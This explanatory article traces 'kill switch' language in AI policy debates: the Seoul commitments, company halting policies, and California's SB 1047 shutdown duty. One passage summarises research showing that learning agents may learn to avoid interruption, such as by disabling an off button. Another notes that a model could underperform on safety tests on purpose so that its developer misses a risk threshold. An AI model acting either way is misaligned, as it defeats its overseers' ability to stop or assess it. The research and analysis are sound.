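# "Kill switch" rhetoric in AI policy debates, 2023 to 2025

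## What did people mean by an AI "kill switch"?

A kill switch is a control that shuts a machine down at once, or a command that remotely locks or wipes a phone or computer. Dictionary.com gives both senses and dates the phrase to between 1950 and 1960. From 2023 to 2025, politicians, company executives, campaigners and reporters applied the phrase to artificial intelligence, mostly to the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used it mostly when arguing over what governments should demand of the companies that build these models.

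People used the term for different things. Some meant a company's promise to stop building a model that looked too dangerous. Others meant a developer's ability to turn off a model already in use, a government's power to order such a shutdown, or a feature in computer chips that would let someone disable them remotely. Only the chip feature would be a device in the ordinary sense, and from 2023 to 2025 it was a proposal.

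### What there is to switch off

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus instructions for calculating with them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described these models to US senators as circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He gave the example of ChatGPT, which he said had 175 billion parameters and learned from several hundred billion words of text.

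Training sets the circuit's weights. Software runs text through the circuit, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output, and repeats. Russell put the number of these small adjustments at quintillions or more. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, uses many specialised chips and costs a great deal of money. When training ends, the result is a file. At two bytes per weight, 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

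Inference is the use of the finished model. A computer loads the weights, takes in a user's text and calculates a reply. Any suitable computer that has the weights file can do this, and many can do it at once. A company with millions of users loads the same weights onto many machines, often in several data centres, and starts or stops copies as demand changes. Cutting the power to one rack of computers therefore stops only the copies on that rack and leaves the weights file intact. To stop the whole model, its developer has to end every running copy, keep new ones from starting, and lock away or delete the stored weights.

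Whether the developer can do all that depends on who holds the file. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while its weights stay on machines the developer owns or rents. An open-weight model (most speakers in these debates said "open source") is one whose weights anyone may download. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases models openly, explained the difference to a House of Lords committee in September 2023, in a session UK Parliament has published. He said OpenAI trains its model, hosts it and builds the chatbot itself. With an open model, one organisation does the training, another adjusts the model for a particular task, and someone else builds the tool that people use. Stability AI had retrained Meta's Llama 2 for better performance within days of its release, and in a month people had downloaded the result about 300,000 times to computers Meta did not control.

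### Four things under one name

The table sets out who would act in each case, and on what.

| Meaning | Who acts | On what | When | Is there a device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting pledge | The company building the model | Its own plans to develop or deploy the model | When it cannot keep the risks below a set level | No, a written promise |
| Shutdown capability | The developer | Training runs and running copies that it controls | During training or at any time after release | No single one; software controls and procedures across many machines |
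| Shutdown order | A government or court | The developer or data centre, which must then stop the model | When the authority finds a danger or a breach of the rules | No, a legal instruction |
| Remote chip disabling | A regulator, or whoever issues the chip's authorisation | The chip, whatever is running on it | When the authorisation expires or proves invalid | Proposed, as part of the chip |

The halting pledge is the furthest from anything with a button, because it depends on executives deciding not to go ahead. After 16 companies signed a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Sloan (2024) described a "so-called kill switch" in the *Fortune* article *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, and explained in the same sentence that this was a policy of halting development of the most advanced models past certain risk thresholds. He also pointed out that the agreement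 had no legal force and that nobody had yet defined the thresholds.

A shutdown capability is closer to what most people would picture. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In July 2026, Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* still used the label for this kind of duty, describing federal legislation that would require companies to remain able to shut down their models at short notice.

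A shutdown order is a requirement to stop a model, which is different from the ability to stop it. A law can require a developer to maintain that ability but let the developer decide whether to use it. An official can also order a shutdown that the developer has no practical way to carry out, because copies of the model are on other people's computers.

One kind of kill switch would disable chips remotely, without going through the AI developer. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* reported on a 2024 paper by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, OpenAI and elsewhere, who discussed adding a small processor to the chip to check a digital certificate. Someone would have to renew the certificate periodically, and without a valid one the chip would slow down or stop. Because this switch acts on hardware, disabling a chip halts whatever it was running,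 harmful or not, but the same model weights can still run on a working chip.

### Where the phrase came from

The simplest kind of kill switch is the emergency stop on a factory machine. A 2006 EU directive requires most machinery to have at least one, and the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* deals mainly with the mushroom-shaped push button. The machine stays in one place, and a worker standing next to it can stop it by pressing the button.

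Phones introduced a wide public to the idea of a "kill switch" as a way to disable something remotely. In 2014 California considered SB 962, a bill against smartphone theft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed it as a mandate for a "kill switch" in every phone sold in the state, arguing that it was risky to require a particular technical fix by law because technology changes faster than statutes. The bill itself used the term "technological solution". According to the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014), the June version required the feature to block calls, texts, browsing and apps for an unauthorised user, except for emergency calls, and to survive a factory reset. The owner could reverse the lock, decline the feature when setting up the phone, or turn it off later. The aim was to make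 stolen phones worthless to resell. The governor signed the bill on 25 August 2014, according to Plural Policy's *SB 962* (2014), and it applied to phones made from July 2015.

Remote chip disabling has a clear precedent in California's phone kill switch, but the chip proposals would let a regulator, rather than the owner, disable the device.

By 2016 people were using the phrase to describe AI research. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied programs that learn by collecting rewards. If a human operator sometimes presses a red button to interrupt such a program during a rewarding task, the program may learn that interruptions reduce its reward and learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the button. Orseau and Armstrong formally defined a program that does not learn to avoid interruptions, then proved that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already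 meets the definition and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change. They assumed the button existed and worked on the program's incentives. Myers (2016) described this work as building a switch in an article for the World Economic Forum, *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*.

Something similar happened in the European Parliament the following year. On 12 January 2017, the news report *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) said that members wanted urgent EU rules such as "kill switches". The full Parliament adopted its text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February. The text is mostly about who pays when a robot causes harm. The phrase appears in an annexed model licence, which advises robot designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. The resolution asked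 the European Commission to propose legislation, so it did not bind manufacturers. The headline had some basis, since members also called for humans to keep control over intelligent machines at all times, but it made a line of design advice sound like the main subject of the vote.

### How it entered the AI debate in 2023

Russell used the phrase at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on 25 July 2023. In the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he asked for "a kill switch" and said its use should be compulsory once a system copies itself or hacks into another machine. His written testimony called the idea a "termination obligation". Providers would have to include a "demonstrably effective" mechanism for ending the operation of a system and of any copies or active offshoots it had created, and would have to use it when they detected conditions such as self-replication.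 He credited the idea to guidelines from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. His spoken version omitted the requirements to shut down copies and to show that the mechanism works.

Russell warned in writing that the spread of open-source language models would make enforcement harder. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who testified beside him, told the senators that companies had already made model weights public and that anyone could cheaply retrain those models for a harmful purpose. Bengio said he did not know how to fix this, but when the chair asked for ideas, he suggested that governments prevent further releases of large models, which would not affect copies already released.

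The same difficulty came up in Britain under the milder name "off switch". Ian Hogarth, who led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, appeared with Brooks before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023. Hogarth said that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch", whereas releasing an open one can be irreversible. Brooks accepted that nobody can call back a released model, but disputed that with closed models one can "just turn off the tap" and be rid of every problem. He also argued that open models have safety advantages because outsiders can inspect and test them.

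On 14 November, the committee questioned Rob Sherman of Meta, which released its Llama models for download, and Owen Larter of Microsoft. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether a company could stop further deployment of a model found to be unsafe, or recall it "like any product recall". Sherman began, "It depends on what the technology is and how it is being used." He then said that the main safeguard was to think about risks before release, and listed others: Meta's guide to responsible use, further training by the businesses that adopt a model, filters on its output, acceptable-use policies and licence terms.

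None of these retrieves a copy, because they either come before release or rely on the person holding the copy to cooperate. Earlier in the session, Sherman had told the peers, as a point in favour of openness, that outside developers had got Meta's first LLaMA model running on a laptop. Together, his answers imply that Meta could not recall a model people had already downloaded, though he never said so directly.

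Larter did not get the same chance. Baroness Stowell said she was conscious of time and asked whether she could move on, unless there was something really different to add, and he replied, "Please." PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* said both men had "dodged the question almost entirely". The magazine's later article on chips repeated the charge and inferred that the answer to the recall question was "currently no". The charge is fair to Sherman but not to Larter, who accepted an offer to pass. The inference is too broad, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model from its users by ceasing to run it. The correct answer to Baroness Stowell's question was yes for hosted models and no for downloaded ones, but nobody said so during the session.

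### Timeline, 2023 to 2025

- **25 July 2023.** Russell asks a US Senate subcommittee for "a kill switch" and for the recall of systems that break the rules.
- **12 September 2023.** Hogarth tells the Lords committee that closed systems offer something closer to an off switch.
- **14 November 2023.** The same committee asks Meta and Microsoft about recalling an unsafe model.
- **2 February 2024.** The committee publishes its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Computer Weekly notes its recommendation that the government closely assess the benefits and risks of open models against closed ones.
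- **7 February 2024.** State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **February 2024.** Researchers from Cambridge and other institutions publish the paper that discusses remote chip disabling.
- **21 May 2024.** Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments, and *Fortune* reports an AI "kill switch".
- **29 September 2024.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **5 August 2025.** The chipmaker Nvidia publishes a statement rejecting "kill switches" in its products.
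- **29 September 2025.** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier models with no full-shutdown clause.

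## What did AI companies promise in Seoul in May 2024?

The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024, six months after a first meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and South Korea, the joint hosts, announced that day that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list in an update of 7 February 2025.

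The core of the document is eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. The opening lines call the commitments "voluntary", and the rest of the document sets no penalty for a company that breaks them. The document does not contain the words "switch" or "shutdown".

### The steps before a company would stop

In the first three paragraphs of the commitments, each company promises to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would find intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to give examples of what would cross them. Finally, it promises to explain which safeguards will keep its models below those levels, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft.

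Under the fourth paragraph, a company whose model reaches a threshold may proceed only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below that threshold. In the paragraph's last sentence, which was behind the headlines, "in the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot find safeguards that would keep the risk that low.

Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would pose an intolerable risk, and its tests show that a new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and tests again. If it now judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can release the model. It has to give up the model only if no safeguards are enough. Much of the coverage missed that reaching a threshold doesn't by itself stop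 a model's development or release.

The clause applies most naturally to a model that a company has not yet finished or released. It could arguably also cover a model already in use, since a company that keeps running a model is still deploying it. But the document contains no procedure for withdrawing a model and does not require companies to be able to withdraw one. For an open-weight model, the promise can only work before release. Several signatories release such models, and two mentioned this in statements welcoming the agreement. Nick Clegg of Meta referred to the recent release of Llama 3, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute said her organisation was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

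### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

Each company sets its own risk thresholds, arranges the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It should take input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it is headquartered, but only "as appropriate", and no outsider has a veto. In the eighth paragraph, companies agree to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks. They also promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society.

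When the summit closed, the UK government announced that 27 countries would work together to develop shared thresholds for dangers such as AI helping people build chemical and biological weapons. Shared thresholds would have given outsiders a standard to check the companies against, but the companies' pledge did not depend on the countries' agreement.

### How the press reported it

Most reporters worked from the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The Associated Press published *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI* (2024) the same day, and SecurityWeek ran a later version as *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*. Fortune ran an article by Sloan, and the technology publication ITPro ran *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.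 Computer Weekly and the Indian news site Firstpost also covered the announcement.

| Source | Wording | Difference from the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| UK government press release | Companies will "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated" | Very close; the thresholds appear further down |
| AP | "pulling the plug"; companies "will have to hit the kill switch" | Suggests a running machine and an obligation |
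| SecurityWeek | Both phrases again, with the plug now on "their cutting-edge systems" | The same, but adds that such promises are "non-binding" |
| Fortune, headline | An AI "kill switch" to prevent "Terminator-style risks" | Suggests a device, and a danger the text does not name |
| Fortune, article by Sloan | A policy of halting development past certain risk thresholds | Leaves out the chance to add safeguards first |
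| Firstpost, headline | Companies will add a kill switch to AI | Turns the promise into a component |
| ITPro, headline | Companies "promised to halt AI development" if models are too dangerous | Close; simplifies the thresholds |
| Computer Weekly, headline | "voluntary safety commitments" | None, but omits the promise to stop |

The press release describes the clause accurately but is less clear that the pledge was voluntary. The government's own paragraphs use the word "voluntary" only in the name of an earlier American agreement. The new pledge is called voluntary only by two of the people quoted underneath, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI. Bengio also welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models" where these posed extreme risks. His wording differs from the text of the pledge, because "halt" implies that something is already under way.

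AP went further in the same direction. "Plug" and "switch" both suggest a machine that is already running, and "will have to" sounds like a legal duty. But AP called the commitments voluntary elsewhere in the story. It also said, later in the "kill switch" sentence, that companies would stop developing or deploying their models, so anyone who read the whole sentence could work out what the phrase meant.

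The second half of Fortune's headline is harder to defend than the first. The commitments cover severe risks, including those from foreseeable use and misuse, and the government's one example was misuse by "bad actors". Neither describes an AI system turning on its makers. Companies could count loss of control among their severe risks, and some later did, but the agreement did not single it out.

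The article is much better than its headline. Sloan defined the phrase, stated the pledge's limits, and quoted the halting clause in full. He also pointed out that the agreement would not apply to companies outside it, including the signatories' competitors. His definition leaves out a step, though, because it says companies would halt once a model passed a threshold, regardless of any safeguards they might add. Firstpost repeated that definition almost word for word.

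### "This isn't a kill switch"

A week after the summit, PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and commerce, asked people in the technology industry about the agreement. Camden Swita, head of AI and machine learning innovation at the software company New Relic, found "kill switch" an "odd" term for it. "This isn't a kill switch," he said, calling the agreement "a soft pact" on ethical standards, like ones technology companies had made before. He thought it would be only as effective as each company allowed.

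Others accepted the phrase but doubted that the arrangement would work. Adnan Masood of the technology firm UST asked what counts as an unacceptable risk "and who decides?" Vaclav Vincalek, a technology consultant, said that companies would have to define risk explicitly and provide auditable reports, including on when they had and had not stopped. He expected companies to push the thresholds as their systems approached them, even if the arrangement had legal backing. The text supports his worry because the company that wants to release a model also sets and interprets the limit.

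One exchange shows how the phrase could lead a discussion astray. PYMNTS asked Swita whether a future, more general AI could circumvent the kill switch. The question makes sense only for a device, and Swita replied that he was far more concerned about what humans would do. (A model could still undermine the pledge by performing badly on purpose in safety tests, so that its developer never learned it had reached a threshold.)

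Reporters still had good reason to put the promise to stop in their headlines. It is the pledge's strongest element, and the only one in the eight paragraphs that could force a company to give up an entire product. The rest concerns assessing, explaining, investing and publishing. The government listed the promise among the three points at the top of its press release, and Bengio singled it out for praise. ITPro's headline, however, conveyed the same idea without the "kill switch" metaphor.

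### What the companies wrote afterwards

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The frameworks would contain the thresholds, so they would determine what the promise to stop meant in practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks most fully. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed this type of policy in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer, but its paper quotes the companies' wording at length.

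By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the original 16 companies, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. Six signatories had published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, and two more late joiners, 01.AI and MiniMax. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI on devices.

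Unless a company publishes its thresholds, the public cannot know where it would stop. The press release highlighted the inclusion of companies from China, but none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) had published a framework.

METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The table shows how these overlap, based on the frameworks' terms in late 2025.

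| Company | Halt deployment? | Halt development? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Withdraw a model, delete its weights or pause training if required protections are missing and stopgaps fail |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Halt development at "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Proceed when it deems the risk acceptable |
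| Meta | Yes | Yes | Stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a potentially catastrophic attack and it cannot reduce the risk |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Pause both until safeguards catch up with the risk |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Restrict deployment if safeguards fall short; pause development if security does |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Hold back a model until safeguards are adequate |
| Naver | Yes | No | Deploy only with safeguards that have proved effective |
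| xAI | Yes | No | Deploy only below set failure rates on particular tests |
| Magic | No | Yes | Halt if its tests for dangerous capabilities are not ready; pause "in the worst case" if a danger appears |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Have mechanisms to pause "when necessary" |
| Cohere | No | No | None |

The Seoul clause covers both developing and deploying. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had written conditions for both.

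The strength of the wording also varies widely. Microsoft's is the plainest, saying that the company will pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Google DeepMind describes when it would consider a risk acceptable, which implies but does not state that it would otherwise stop. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership accept remaining risks when deciding on a release. Meta's "uniquely" appears to mean that the company need not stop if people could get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

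xAI came closest to a trigger that an outsider could check. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Those are clear numbers, though the second is a low bar for a product that people rely on for information.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Of the frameworks in the table, Anthropic's came closest to what the public might imagine as a kill switch. Under the version in force in 2025, if the company could not put required protections in place and temporary measures also failed, it would withdraw the model from users and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security against theft, it would delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of comparably capable models until its security met the standard.

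Anthropic did not keep this commitment. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, states that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections, but the new version omits this wording. METR's figures of nine and eight predate the change.

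Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the protections needed for more capable models. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

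Anthropic's old policy was less firm than Semafor's description of it as a "binary trigger" suggests, because a footnote had always contained an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the commitment as binding, and the company failed to correct them.

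Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while publishing a report that admits to high risk probably won't. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Still, on balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They also note that a company that must stop at a threshold has a reason not to declare that it has reached it. The same incentive exists under the Seoul pledge, where every signatory judges its own models.

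Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, still includes some conditions for delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that contribute to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It will also delay if all competitors with similar models have strong protections and its own are worse. In other cases, it says it "would strongly consider pausing". In a note on an April revision, Anthropic said it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

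Anthropic's 2026 policy allows it to proceed when the risk from AI across the industry is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to that risk, if its board and a separate oversight trust approve. This is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul clause, which makes no exception for what competitors do. However, the Seoul document's introduction says that companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may change if they publish their reasons. Those paragraphs include the promise not to develop or deploy, and Anthropic did publish its reasons. On this reading, a company can drop the best-known part of the pledge and still be a signatory.

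Later promises had a different emphasis. On 29 September 2026, six of the Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed another set of voluntary commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). These commitments focus on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

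Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless announced a six-week delay to the company's latest frontier model and said he could extend it if progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause applied to general release. Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version was still current, so the company had paused a release without restoring its promise to do so.

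## What did SB 1047's "full shutdown" clause require?

SB 1047 would have put into California law some of what companies promised in Seoul. It would also have required them to be able to turn a model off, which they had not promised there. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, and both houses had passed it by 29 August. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

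Wiener wanted to keep the largest AI models from causing "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight; or comparably grave harm. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power worth more than $100 million. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, could also produce a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 18 June, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, so the committee knew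 of no existing model that the bill would cover.

### The duty in the final text

In the version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the duty takes up one line. Before starting to train a covered model, its developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
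- a covered model "controlled by a developer"
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer"

In SB 1047, "derivative" includes even exact copies of a model, as well as copies combined with other software and some modified copies. A company running the same weights on a thousand machines would have had one covered model and many derivatives.

The first item on the list is the training run itself, so the developer needed a way to stop training from the first day, before there was a model to shut down.

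The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, notes that developers could choose how to perform a full shutdown. The clause also set no time limit for "promptly", although the same bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, but the clause did not require a trial shutdown.

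The clause also did not require a developer to delete anything. The definition concerns "the cessation of operation", and a stored file of weights is not operating. A developer that stopped every running copy and kept the file would have carried out a full shutdown, and could have restarted the model the next day unless another rule or a court prevented it.

After the June hearing, legislators added a requirement that a developer carrying out a full shutdown take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that had come to depend on the model. The addition fits awkwardly with the definition of a full shutdown, which stops all the derivatives a developer controls. It refers to the risk of shutting down "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that a developer might leave some of them running. A developer that left a copy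 running at a power company could probably have defended its choice, but it would not have carried out a full shutdown.

The developer's duties also did not apply to a product or service to the extent that they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract. In principle, a federal agency could have negotiated for a copy that the developer could not turn off.

### Who would decide on a shutdown

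It was initially up to the developer to decide when a full shutdown was warranted. Before training, it had to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail the conditions under which the developer "would enact a full shutdown". The bill set no conditions of its own.

The developer had to publish the protocol, but it could redact passages where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that was confidential by law. It could redact the shutdown conditions on the same grounds. A company might have argued, for instance, that publishing them would show an attacker which behaviour to avoid. California's Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

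The Seoul pledge also lets each company set its own limits, but SB 1047 would have bound a company to what it wrote. The bill required the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer was following it, and the developer had to ensure that it was "implemented as written". A company that named a condition for shutdown and then ignored it would have broken the law. It could still have loosened the condition beforehand, as long as the protocol as a whole continued to meet the bill's standard of care, but it would have had to publish any material change within 30 days.

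Another provision could have forced a developer to withdraw a model, regardless of its protocol. The bill would have prohibited using a covered model, or making it available, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, even if the developer discovered that risk after release. This would not have required a full shutdown, because the developer could have kept running the model exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

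The final bill did not let any state official or regulator order a shutdown directly. The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the rules, and a judge would then decide on a remedy. Wiener said at an Assembly hearing that "you don't have to get permission from the government" to develop or release a model, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

The final text lets the court grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it, and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". It does not mention shutdown orders, but the wording is broad enough that a judge could probably have issued one if the violation was serious and no milder order would be enough. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that supported the bill, gives more modest examples, such as ordering a developer to fix an egregious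 vulnerability or reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute the model commercially. It also explains that a court could do this before any critical harm had occurred.

From 2026, a court could have fined a developer for breaching its safety duties, but only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. A developer that had never built a shutdown capability, and whose model had caused no harm and posed no imminent threat, would therefore have faced an order to build one but no fine.

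In the California Legislature's earlier text of 8 April, the court's options included "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model" and, separately, the deletion of the model and its weights. A court could order deletion only if there was actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The text of 5 June kept both orders, but for violations before 2026 a court could not order deletion and could order a shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat. The final version dropped all of this wording. That made the bill sound milder, but it also meant that the court's general power to grant an injunction no longer depended on harm or imminent danger.

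### What data centres had to be able to do

Developers often train and run models on someone else's machines. The bill placed a separate shutdown duty on anyone operating a "computing cluster", a group of fast-networked machines suitable for training AI and capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of the minimum size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

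When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the machines for. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models" under that customer's control.

The operators' duty does not fit the bill's definition of "full shutdown". The definition covers training runs, covered models and derivatives, but operators had to be able to enact a full shutdown of "resources", which presumably means machines. Their duty was also wider than the developer's in one way, because it referred to "models" rather than covered models. Once a customer's usage was large enough, the operator had to be able to stop everything the customer was running, including small models that the bill did not otherwise cover.

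Early versions required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", without specifying who would declare one. The final text dropped that condition without replacing it, so operators needed the ability but had no instructions about when to use it. In practice, they would probably have acted on a court order or under their contracts with customers. Operators that neglected the duty could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

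### How the definition changed

The definition of "full shutdown" changed several times before the final version, and much of what people said about the clause in 2024 referred to an earlier one. The table compares four versions.

| Version | What had to stop | Whose copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | The covered model, with all copies and derivative models | Those on computers and storage devices held by "a person" |
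| 5 June | The same | Those held by the developer or a computing cluster operator, except under licences that were neither discretionary nor separately negotiated |
| 20 June | "Any of": training, a covered model, all derivatives | Derivatives "controlled by a developer"; no limit stated for the covered model |
| 22 August and final | "All of": training, a covered model, all derivatives | Models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

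The California Legislature's introduced text is the broadest and the hardest to interpret. It covered every copy on devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including devices that someone else provided remotely by agreement. The bill defined "person" as almost any individual or organisation outside government. On a wide reading, a developer had to be able to stop its model on every privately held computer in the world. On a narrow reading, "a person" meant whoever was carrying out the shutdown, so only the developer's own machines counted. The narrow reading is more practical, but the wide one fits the wording better, since the drafters had defined "developer" and could have used that term here.

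The headline of the law firm Benesch's *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), published within eight days of the bill's introduction, described it as requiring "a Kill Switch". The legislature's own staff also used the term. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explained the "kill switch" as the ability to stop a model, with all its copies and derivatives, "on all computers and storage devices". That paraphrase left out the words about custody, control and possession, so it gave readers only the wide reading. Anyone who thought in the spring of 2024 that the bill required a switch reaching into other people's computers could cite an official document.

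The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or a person operating a computing cluster. It also excluded any model to which someone had access under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. The standard licence of an open-weight model meets both conditions. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* connects the exclusion to open-source supporters' worries that only closed models could comply.

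The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, reasonably called the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". Members of the public also use hosted chatbots under standard, non-negotiated terms. If those terms count as a licence, the exclusion could have removed a developer's own hosted service from the definition, which can't have been the intention.

The Assembly committee rewrote the clause in the 20 June version of the bill to make clear that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without altering the model itself, and that the requirement did not cover derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee promised in its analysis that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

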